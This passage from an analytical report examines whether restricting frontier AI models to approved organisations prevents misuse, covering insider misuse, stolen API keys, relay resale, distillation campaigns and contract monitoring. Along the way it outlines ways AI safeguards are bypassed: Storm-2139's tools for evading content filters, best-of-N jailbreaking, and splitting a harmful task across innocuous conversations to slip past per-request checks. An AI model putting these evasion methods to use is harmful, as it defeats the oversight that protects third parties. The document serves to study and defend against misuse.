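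A log of who asked for what, and when, lets investigators reconstruct misuse. It might also have exposed the Discord group, if somebody had checked whether everyone using Mythos had permission. Under zero data retention, the customer may hold the only full record, so it should keep that record where its own administrators can't alter it. Somebody also has to read the log, and staff who review alerts may hesitate to accuse a colleague.

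Developers already require some of these controls as a condition of access, as OpenAI does for GPT-Rosalind, and they could require the rest. With little extra effort, they could also ask each customer for a list of users with their employer, role and length of service, and remove anyone who hadn't used the model for a month. In the invented example, halving the number of users halves the expected number of misusers, if the users removed are no more honest than those who stay.

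### Few, identifiable and with much to lose

Defenders of enterprise-only access can reply that five misusers is a very good result. In the earlier worked example, 5,000 petty criminals got the model when the developer sold it to everyone. Unlike an anonymous subscriber, an employee also works for a company that knows their name, their address and usually their face. They could lose a well-paid career and go to prison, as Williams did. Most people who could profit from betraying an employer never try, and deterrence is probably part of the reason.

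I find this convincing as an argument that restricting access is safer than selling to the public, at least with respect to insiders. Any insider who would misuse a restricted model could also misuse a publicly sold one, and so could everyone else. The argument is weaker if approved users get a more permissive model than the public does.

Deterrence also depends on people expecting to get caught. Williams sold his employer's secrets for three years. Goldberg and Martin carried out their attacks in 2023 but weren't indicted until October 2025. Goldberg told the FBI that he had been trying to get out of debt, according to an agent's affidavit. Someone in debt may care more about the money they need this month than about a possible trial in two years. All three men were identifiable, which helped to convict them but didn't protect their victims.

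The lack of insider cases in Anthropic's misuse reports doesn't show that the rate is very low. Suppose 5,000 people had used a restricted model and the developer was certain to catch any misuse. If it found none, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,700 at the usual 95% confidence level, slightly higher than the rate in the example. If the developer caught only half of the misusers, the upper limit would be about one in 830.

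The reply fails almost completely for a North Korean worker with a stolen identity. The name on the account is someone else's, the work history is fake, and American prosecutors can rarely reach the worker. Customers could exclude most such workers by limiting access to staff who have worked there for at least a year and have met colleagues in person. That rule would not have stopped Williams, who ran the company.

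## How often are corporate keys stolen, and what are they used for?

An outsider who can't get a job at an approved company may still be able to steal its API key. The developer's servers check that the key is valid, not who is sending it, so the thief's requests arrive under the approved company's name. Vetting the company's owners, staff and purpose gives no protection against this. If the company has a version of the model that refuses less, the thief gets that version too.

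Single requests rarely reveal a thief, because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. Total volume is more revealing, but even a huge jump can look normal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that someone stole one of its keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of AI over three weeks. The jump did not stand out to METR's staff because they were used to enormous test runs and odd error messages. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted them. The key worked only for publicly available models, but a Glasswing member scanning millions of lines of code could overlook a thief for similar reasons.

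### Leaked keys and working keys

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets (passwords, keys and similar strings), publishes the largest regular count of them. It scans the changes that programmers post publicly on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets in 2025, up 34% on the year before. About 1.28 million of them, or one in 22, were for AI services, up 81%. According to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), leaked secrets have grown by 152% since 2021 and GitHub's public developers by 98%, so leaks per developer rose by about 27%.

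These figures count leaked secrets rather than companies, so one careless programmer can add dozens, and a student's trial key counts the same as a bank's. Nobody knows how many keys are in use, so we can't use these figures to estimate how likely a particular company is to leak one. Companies are even less careful with code they think is private. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Fewer people can see the secrets in internal repositories, but insiders can, and so can anyone who has stolen an employee's login.

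Many leaked keys keep working for years because their owners don't cancel them. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% a year later.

Large, reputable organisations leak keys too. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 million web pages and found 1,748 credentials for 14 providers of services such as cloud computing and payments. That is only about one per 5,700 pages, but the organisations affected included global banks and core infrastructure providers, the kind of customers Glasswing admits. The credentials often stayed exposed for months or years.

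The most careful study of AI access in particular covers iPhone apps. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,092 of the 5,619 apps that came up in App Store searches for AI terms. They dropped apps they couldn't run and apps with no visible AI feature, which left 444. They examined what each app sent when someone used its AI feature, and tested any access it exposed with one harmless request.

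| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
| Tested | 444 |
| Appeared to expose AI access | 421 |
| Exposed access that worked | 282 |
| Exposed an AI provider's own key that worked | 54 |
| Still exposed working access 90 days after the researchers warned the developers | 66 |

Of the tested apps, 64% exposed working access, but only 12% exposed an AI provider's key. The other exposed apps let an outsider send requests through the app maker's server without having the key. This difference matters more to a thief who wants full use of the model than to the app maker, who pays either way.

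The paper's detailed results show that 66 of the 282 apps (23%) still exposed working access after 90 days. Developers had fixed 78, and the other 138 had gone offline, hit a usage limit or returned errors. The abstract's figure of 72% counts those 138 as exploitable too, which the detailed results don't support. At most five of the 54 provider keys still worked. That is a much lower share than the 64% GitGuardian found after about four years, perhaps because Gao and colleagues told the developers about the problem.

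Neither figure necessarily applies to a bank or a power company. The median leaking app had 16 user ratings, and the researchers excluded apps that required enterprise credentials. None of the 15 finance and medical apps they tested leaked, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

### Keys that reach a restricted model

These surveys don't measure how many leaked keys open a restricted model. GitGuardian's count ended in December 2025, before the restricted releases of 2026. Gao and colleagues checked whether access worked but did not check whether the account had special approval. The number is probably tiny compared with 1.28 million, because few customers have such approval.

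Old leaks could still become dangerous. Suppose a company leaked a key in 2025, never cancelled it, and was approved to use a restricted model in 2026. If the developer enabled the model for the company's whole account, anyone with the old key could use the model. The developer can avoid this by issuing a new key and allowing only that key to access the model.

METR already separates its keys in this way, with additional barriers around those for non-public models and for models without their usual safeguards. The thief who took its public-model key never reached those keys. In May 2026 other attackers, apparently seeking money and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's systems. METR believes that they got no private data either. METR was partly lucky, because a fault had left some sensitive model outputs accessible to anyone who found it. An independent researcher reported the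 fault, and the attackers seem not to have noticed it.

The Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model also failed. These failures are encouraging, but a successful thief has no reason to announce the theft, and the victim may not know about it. The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview became public only because someone told reporters.

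### Storm-2139

A lawsuit by Microsoft gives the fullest public account of what a criminal group did with corporate keys. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using keys stolen from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. On December 19, it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reported that Microsoft accused them of breaking computer fraud, racketeering, copyright and trademark laws, among others.

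Microsoft didn't know at first exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. Its complaint described "systematic API Key theft" from multiple customers, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Microsoft Sues Hackers for Manipulating Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft later concluded that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, had collected customer credentials exposed in public sources.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes three roles in the group. Creators wrote tools to bypass the AI services' safeguards. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often with several levels of service and payment. Users then made images with the tools. Microsoft's proposed amended complaint lists misogynistic pictures, nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities, and other sexually explicit content. Microsoft didn't name the celebrities and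 kept the images out of its filings.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. When the filings became public in January 2025, members started to blame one another. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members emailed the lawyers to accuse others. One email described a service with over 3,500 users, but that number is unreliable because the sender was anonymous and had a grudge.

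Microsoft then amended its complaint to name four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and other countries. There appears to be no public report of a final judgment, so these remain allegations.

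Stricter vetting of Azure's customers would not have prevented the thefts, because the customers were victims. The lawsuit disrupted the group, but Microsoft filed it five months after noticing the misuse, and an American judgment would be hard to enforce against someone in Iran. Cancelling a stolen key is faster, taking only minutes once someone knows it was stolen.

### Stolen AI access in cloud accounts

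LLMjacking is security researchers' term for stealing access to large language models (LLMs) and using it at the victim's expense. The security firm Sysdig identified it in May 2024. By that September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that it could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Some thieves wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people banned by an AI company or to buyers in sanctioned countries. Vetting customers is largely meant to keep such people out.

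Sysdig also saw thieves try to switch on models that the victim hadn't been using. If a cloud company resells a restricted model such as GPT-6 Cyber and lets an account's administrator turn it on without further checks, someone who steals the administrator's login could do the same. Requiring OpenAI's approval for each account would limit this risk to logins stolen from approved customers.

The latest figures come from Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, which investigated multiple thefts in 2026 from financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents and totalled $1 million at some organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*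 (2026) reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the reselling to others. Thieves are also getting faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes attackers compromising thousands of credentials in under six hours.

Mandiant's cases don't show how often keys are stolen, because Mandiant mainly sees victims who call for help. The cases probably also overrepresent resellers, because victims are more likely to notice the enormous bill from a key resold to hundreds of people. A spy who needs the model for an afternoon might add 1% to the victim's usual spending. The French-speaking hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier show that some thieves use stolen keys to attack other organisations. Nobody has measured what share of stolen access goes to such attacks and what share goes to homework or role-play.

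### The Fireworks breaches

Intruders may also steal keys that companies have given to their suppliers. Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on October 6, 2026 that an intruder had misused its internal credentials. The intruder had reached API keys and other secrets that a limited number of customers had stored with Fireworks. On October 24, the intruder also got into Fireworks' development machines, after an attack on a cloud company that hosted its research machines. By November 9, Fireworks had found that the intruder had also reached billing records, datasets and incomplete model weights. It linked the breaches to a group that sells stolen AI access.

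Three customers have traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, sets out what each has disclosed:

- **Uber** said that an attacker used its supplier's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data on October 7, and that its own alerts never went off.
- **Cursor**, which makes a coding tool, said that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered Claude Code extension, which Cursor's marketplace distributed for about 11 hours.
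- **Notion**, which makes workplace software, said that the stolen data included chats with its AI assistant.

David cautions that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three. Notion's experience also shows that a customer may learn only slowly what data was affected. When Fireworks first contacted it on November 2, Notion found only synthetic test data in the affected set. The final dataset, which Fireworks confirmed on November 8, contained real chats, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected.

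Nobody has reported that the keys stolen from Fireworks gave access to a restricted model. Other suppliers also hold keys to hosted models. Braintrust, which helps companies evaluate their AI systems, urged customers to replace their keys after intruders accessed one of its cloud accounts in May, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Even if an AI developer vets a bank thoroughly, it might never learn that the bank gave its key to a start-up.

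### How much protection can a key have?

Suppose that 200 approved organisations each have five keys to a restricted model, and that thieves steal 1% of the keys each year. These numbers are invented, because no survey gives a theft rate for such keys. The ten keys stolen each year would give the thieves 5,040 hours of access in total if each worked for three weeks, as METR's did, but ten hours at most if each expired after an hour.

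That is a very large improvement if the thief can't get another key. But a thief who still has access to the customer's systems may be able to take each new key as it arrives. The speed of the 2025 espionage campaign suggests that a thief can do damage even in an hour.

Developers also make mistakes with token expiry. Gao and colleagues found 136 apps that relied on temporary tokens. Of these, 51 rejected the old token after 90 days, but 30 still accepted it, and one token was valid for 100 years.

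Other controls fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them:

| Control | What it prevents | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Long use of a copied key | The thief can keep getting new ones |
| Network limits | Use of a key from outside approved networks | The thief is already inside one |
| Hardware-bound login | Use of a copied password or key | The thief takes over a session that is already open |
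| Spending limits and alerts | Large-scale use or resale | The thief uses little, or the customer normally uses a lot |

Network limits would probably help most with keys that leak in public code, because a stranger who found one couldn't use it from outside the allowed network. They help less when an attacker breaks into a supplier that has legitimate access, as happened at Fireworks.

Hardware-bound login keeps the secret inside a physical device, like the security keys that individual Daybreak users need, so the secret can't be copied. This protects a person's login but not a program that runs overnight, which needs an equivalent secret locked into the machine it runs on. The session after login also needs protection, because Google found attackers getting past multi-factor authentication by stealing active sessions.

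A spending limit is the simplest control, but METR had no way to set one on the key it lost. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and it now monitors its keys for unusual use. An alert set at twice normal spending would detect a reseller who ran up $100,000 in a day, but not a spy who added 1% to the usual spending.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by connecting to other software, make it harder to keep credentials secret. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 520 agent add-ons with credential leaks. Routine debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates storing the key in a separate vault that the agent cannot access.

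### What a small programme can require

A developer with millions of customers can't insist on all of this, because someone whose app has 16 ratings would switch to a rival rather than buy security hardware and register a fixed network address. But a developer with 200 approved organisations, all of which badly want the model, can make strict security a condition of access. It could ban permanent keys, require a separate credential for the restricted model, set a low spending limit and forbid customers to share access with suppliers without permission. It could enforce most of these rules on its own servers by rejecting any request that breaks them.

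Suppose the developer in the example allowed each organisation only one key and these protections cut the annual theft rate to 0.1%. The expected number of stolen keys would fall from ten a year to 0.2, with an 18% chance of at least one theft. This is a good argument for enterprise-only access even if the developer can't judge its customers' intentions, because an honest customer is safer if it accepts strict security.

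The theft rate might not fall that far, because a key to a restricted model is a more valuable target than an ordinary one. Thieves who collect keys from public code would mostly fail against these controls, but a state hacking team could spend months targeting a single approved company.

Strict conditions would also be hardest to meet for some of the defenders who most need help. Microsoft can restrict a model to a few secured machines without much trouble, but a small water company may have nobody who can set up such machines. The developer could give these customers a narrower product, like Anthropic's code scanner, though its login would need protection too.

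## Can access be resold to people the provider would refuse?

Someone who can't steal a key can often buy access from a person who already has an account. This is so easy for models on public sale that the developer's refusal may do little to keep someone out. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell their models in China, but relays, the unauthorised services that resell model access, advertise there openly and often undercut the official price. It is much less clear whether anyone has resold a model that only selected partners can use.

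### Who supplies, runs and uses relays

The fullest account of the trade is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, written by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, for the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. It describes a supply chain in which few people do more than one or two jobs. Suppliers open or acquire accounts in bulk and provide the phone numbers and payment cards that registration requires. Relay operators pool the accounts, forward customers' requests from a server abroad, and replace accounts as the developer bans them. The customers include programmers, companies, professors, students and smaller resellers. If a developer shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and a new operator can start work within hours.

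Resellers make little effort to hide. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that resellers take payment in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. Cryptocurrency also helps finance the market, according to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026).

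Qian found that relays usually charge 70 to 90% less than Anthropic does. A month later, Matt Lenhard, who tracks 49 relays, found median discounts of 94 to 98% at the ten cheapest (Lenhard 2026, *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*). One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude use for 425 yuan, or about $60.

Relays can charge so little partly because they pay little for access. They use free trial credit, student and company discounts, unused allowances, and flat-rate subscriptions split among several people. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, and some operators use stolen keys. Operators may also save money by answering with a cheaper model than the customer ordered. They can also keep every prompt and answer that passes through their servers. According to Qian, several Chinese developers say, in effect, that operators offer access mainly to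 collect these records and sell them, although Qian could not verify how many operators do so.

Those records are a risk to attackers as well as students, because a spy who sends a victim's network details through a stranger's relay gives that stranger evidence of the crime. A well-funded group can avoid this by running its own relay with free software. According to SOCRadar, Mandiant said a China-linked hacking group uses two of the common open-source relay tools.

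The security firm Team Cymru tried to measure the resale market by scanning the internet for servers running relay software. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days, and the count later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). The first 10,867 were spread over 457 hosting networks, none with more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down the market.

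Many of the 80,000 servers may be relays shared by a few colleagues or friends rather than businesses. In one cluster that Team Cymru examined closely, just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru considered this consistent with large-scale automated querying but could not read the requests. A programming agent that keeps resending a large body of code would also upload far more than it received.

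Free access is a growing part of the supply. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free AI products into a general-purpose API. These drew on 64 services, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026. That share somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the search could only find projects that were still online and older ones may have disappeared. About a fifth of the routes the researchers traced could choose between or rotate through accounts, which lets one person use many people's free allowances.

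A partner-only model has no free tier, so this supply would not exist at first. But an approved customer could create some by accident. Hou and colleagues cite a project that used Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to do programming work. If a bank built a public chatbot on a restricted model, strangers could try the same thing.

### Accounts that have passed an identity check

Anthropic has made its public models harder to reach from China. In September 2025, it barred companies majority-owned by firms in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. In April 2026, it began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that suppliers responded by finding ways to provide verified identities too.

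Some of these identities are forged with AI, and others belong to real people. Qian's informal conversations and desk research suggest that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the checks in person. A similar trade already existed around Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises. Dealers sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

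A live selfie can't expose this kind of resale, because the person taking it matches the document but won't be the one using the account. The people recruited may also be harmed, since whoever buys their identity can use it again for a fraudulent loan or bank account.

Qian infers that a terrorist could plausibly reach a frontier model the same way. That is reasonable if a model requires only proof of identity. It doesn't follow for Anthropic's Red Team tier, where a recruit would also need a registered company, qualified colleagues and recent clients. But individuals can apply for the lowest tier for Mythos models, so there may now be accounts for restricted models that a single person could verify and sell. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a security key, which makes casual sharing harder, but a willing seller could hand over the key as well. Nobody appears to have published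 evidence that either kind of account has been sold.

### What the buyers get

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 had used at least one unofficial relay service. The researchers traced those services' addresses through other published code and identified 17 services that 187 academic papers had used. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Many customers of relays don't get the model they paid for.

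They then bought access to eight models from each of three services, for 24 endpoints in total. They sent each endpoint questions designed to reveal a model's characteristic way of answering, and compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and three more matched the right model unusually poorly. When the researchers tried the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly failed endpoints serving the correct model 3% of the time. At that rate, about one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm.

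The failures weren't all attempts to pass off something worse. The detailed results break down as follows:

| Closest match | Failed endpoints |
|---|---|
| A different developer's model | 4 |
| A stronger or newer model from the same developer | 4 |
| Another version of the same DeepSeek model family | 3 |

The most suspicious result was for GPT-5, the most expensive kind of product tested. Two of the three services appeared to answer with a small Chinese open-weight model instead.

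Poor answers from a relay don't prove that it substituted a different model. Qian and others cite another of the paper's results as evidence of substitution. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the researchers bought access from Google, but only 37% through the relays. But all three relays' versions matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the identity test. The relays may have made the genuine model much less useful by altering the instructions sent to it or cutting its answers short.

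In a later study of current models, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 third-party services, some of which may be authorised. For each model they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the answers with those from the developer's own API.

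Seven of the ten cheap services gave answers that differed significantly from the official ones for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged full price or more. With so few services, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, the conclusion changed for seven of the 35 combinations of service and model. Five services also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments developers bill for) than the official API did for the same request.

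Eleven of the 20 services passed the first round, so at least some customers probably do get the genuine model. But a service can pass while still substituting another model for some requests. In a simulation where a relay answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with a cheaper OpenAI model, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose services that had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal, and these may be more honest than the cheapest Chinese relays.

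When a reseller passes off a weaker model as a frontier one, it provides some protection against misuse that the developer didn't plan. An attacker who pays for Claude but gets a 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be able to break into a bank with it. But this protection is unreliable, and it is weakest against a skilled buyer who tests several relays and stays with one that works.

### The distillation campaigns

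AI companies made the largest documented use of resold access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers.

| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |
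| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, programming and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies |

Anthropic states that it identified each lab with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

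The labs reached Claude through commercial relays. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, so an individual account didn't need to look unusual. Anthropic found the campaigns by noticing thousands of similar requests across many accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

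Anthropic competes with these labs and favours tighter export controls, which gives it a reason to stress the threat. The NSA, the FBI and CISA have since made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on September 8, which names the same three labs along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies date the campaigns to at least late 2024 and believe that the Chinese government probably knew about them.

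Anthropic reports that it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because these were "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". Security research is also the main reason for admitting people to restricted cyber models. Because that access is valuable, it will attract people who pretend to be researchers.

But Anthropic gives no fraud rate for any of the three routes, so the remark doesn't show what share of such applicants are frauds. Anthropic also doesn't describe the checks those programmes used before February. Some may have asked for little more than a university email address or a short form. The accounts gave access to models that anyone in a supported country could buy, so they don't show that the same frauds could have joined Project Glasswing.

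Resale for distillation could do more lasting damage than resale to a single hacker. Once a lab has trained its own model on the original model's answers, banning the accounts doesn't remove what the new model has learned. If the lab then publishes the new model's parameters, anyone can use it, including people every developer would refuse. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. As of August 2026, it had found no attempts to distil the Mythos models.

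### Has a relay sold a partner-only model?

Nobody has publicly shown that a relay supplied a genuine partner-only model. The closest case is an allegation in Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing*, which reported that Anthropic gave selected testers an unreleased model on June 3, 2026. Within hours, someone allegedly resold access through a Chinese relay for $16 per million input tokens, well above Anthropic's standard prices. Anthropic then reportedly paused access for the wider group of testers.

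Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of this. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions as Anthropic Expands Mythos* notes that Anthropic never announced a model called Oceanus, and that the evidence consists of third-party reports and social media posts. The story could be true, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 six days later and had probably been testing something. But a relay can list a model under any name, and no one has published a test of what its customers received. Even if the report is accurate, the leak came from a tester, not a Glasswing member.

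Neither of two other incidents shows that access was resold. The Discord group described earlier used Mythos Preview, but there is no sign that it sold access. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that a China-linked group was suspected of accessing Mythos, but the public reports don't explain how. The group could have used a relay, a stolen key or an insider, or it may not have had access at all. Anthropic says that officials didn't raise China in the talks over the export limits, according to AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos*.

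Fakes make this question harder to answer, and they are probably more common for restricted models than for public ones. A customer can compare a relay's version of Claude Opus with the official one, but has nothing to compare "Mythos" with. Outside researchers have the same problem, since both identity studies relied on official access as a reference. Opportunists also exploit the name itself. BforeAI's *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026) counted 3,188 web domains that used the Claude or Mythos names between April 1 and May 15, although not all of them offered access to a model.

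Relays also buy from one another. BestHub's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services* reports that researchers set up their own relay, deliberately leaked its key on Chinese forums and Telegram, and found at least seven other relays using the key within days. Suppose 50 relays list a restricted model, but 45 are selling something else and the other five all depend on one leaked account. Counting the listings would give 50 leaks when there was only one, which the developer could end by banning that account.

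Real resale could also go unnoticed, because a seller with genuine access to Mythos would have good reason to offer it privately to a few rich buyers instead of listing it publicly. We can therefore conclude from the lack of a confirmed public sale that restricted models aren't widely available through the ordinary relay market, but we can conclude much less about private deals.

### What a short customer list changes

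A relay that sells public models can keep replacing the accounts it loses because new ones cost almost nothing. To sell a partner-only model, it would have to corrupt, deceive or rob one of a few hundred organisations. The network that Anthropic found had a hundred times as many accounts as Project Glasswing had members in June.

This makes resale much more expensive. Suppose a relay can use an account for a fixed number of customer-days before the developer notices and bans the account. A customer-day is one customer using the account for one day. The costs below are invented and exclude charges for using the model.

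| Kind of account | Cost to obtain | Customer-days before a ban | Cost per customer-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | $5 | 1,000 | Half a cent |
| Verified individual | $500 | 1,000 | 50 cents |
| Approved organisation | $50,000 | 1,000 | $50 |
| Approved organisation, banned quickly | $50,000 | 10 | $5,000 |

At $50 a day, most students and hobbyists and many petty criminals would buy something else, but a ransomware gang hoping for a million-dollar ransom would readily pay that. The last row suggests that fast detection can deter more buyers than strict vetting alone. Selling to more people spreads the cost of the account, but it also creates more unusual traffic, which leads to an earlier ban.

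A short customer list also makes leaks easier to trace. If a relay claims to sell a restricted model, the developer can buy access, send a distinctive request and look for it on its own servers. If the request arrives, the developer learns which customer's account carried it and, with 200 customers, can call that customer to ask what happened. If it never arrives, the relay is probably selling a fake. This test would not work against a private seller whom the developer never finds, and a relay might recognise and refuse a suspicious buyer.

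These advantages shrink as the list grows. Now that individuals can join the lowest Mythos tier, a reseller no longer has to get inside an organisation. If that tier grows to tens of thousands of members, resale of its accounts will look more like the market Qian describes, with a higher price for each verified identity. The developer could keep much of the advantage by giving individuals a less capable or less permissive version with tight usage limits, which would make each resold account less valuable.

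Some resale may also look like ordinary business. An approved security firm that runs Claude for its clients could take on clients Anthropic would refuse and send them reports on other people's networks. The firm's requests would come from an approved account, in plausible numbers, and involve the kind of work Anthropic had approved. To catch this, Anthropic would have to check who received the reports as well as who owned the networks.

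## Do contracts and monitoring catch misuse by approved customers?

After approving a customer, a developer relies on a contract to set the rules and on monitoring to detect violations. A contract can deter a company with money and a reputation to lose, but it doesn't bind a thief who steals the company's key. Monitoring could catch misuse by either, but it works best with stored records, which banks, hospitals and law firms are often unwilling to let a supplier keep. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the second half of 2026 looking for a way around this conflict. Neither appears to have published figures on how much misuse its monitoring catches among approved customers.

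### What a contract adds

Business software contracts usually list permitted uses, forbid customers to resell access, and hold them responsible for anyone they share it with. If a customer breaks these rules, the developer can cut it off or sue without proving a crime. For example, if a contract limits a security firm to authorised targets, an employee who uses the model to map a stranger's network has broken that rule, even though they may not have broken any law yet.

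The contract also gives the customer a reason to supervise its own staff. OpenAI lets some business customers keep their prompts and answers out of its abuse-monitoring logs, but its data terms make those customers "responsible for ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies". A bank, for example, can do this better than OpenAI because it knows who its employees are and what they should be working on.

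Developers can punish a breach in several ways. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party summary, lists throttling, suspension and permanent termination. OpenAI considers how severe a violation is and whether the customer has broken the rules before, and it reverses a decision if an appeal succeeds. Suspension is probably a stronger threat than a lawsuit because it takes effect at once and would quickly disrupt a company whose programmers use the model all day.

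A contract deters customers more when they have more to lose. As an invented example, suppose a company could earn $200,000 by misusing a model, with a 10% chance that the developer finds out and wins $5 million in damages. A company with $50 million in assets should expect to lose $500,000, so the misuse isn't worth it. A shell company with $5,000 in the bank should expect to lose only $500, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose only $5,000, and its owner could register another company the next day.

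Real damages might be much lower than $5 million. Business contracts commonly cap what either side can owe, often at about a year's fees. The developer's losses may also be small, because the main victim of an attack is usually a third party with no contract with the customer. Losing access and reputation probably deters an established company more than damages do. A security-testing firm, for example, would struggle to keep its clients if Anthropic expelled it for attacking someone who hadn't hired it.

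An employee acting alone has different incentives, because the employee keeps the $200,000 while the employer faces the claim. The contract may still help indirectly if it leads the employer to use named logins and read its logs.

A developer can also require customers to impose the same rules on their subcontractors. This would help with a careless supplier, but no clause would have stopped the intruder who reached the keys of Fireworks AI's customers. A right to audit could be more useful, because the developer could compare a customer's user list with its payroll or ask who authorised a particular test. But a dishonest customer would have time to prepare, as the buyer of Supermicro's servers allegedly did by filling a warehouse with replicas.

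### Why the developer needs records

Under zero data retention, the developer's software can check each request only as it arrives. This works if a single request is plainly malicious. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a harder case in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In one conversation, someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

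Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds would be 78%. Software can easily detect so many near-identical requests, but only if it can compare them.

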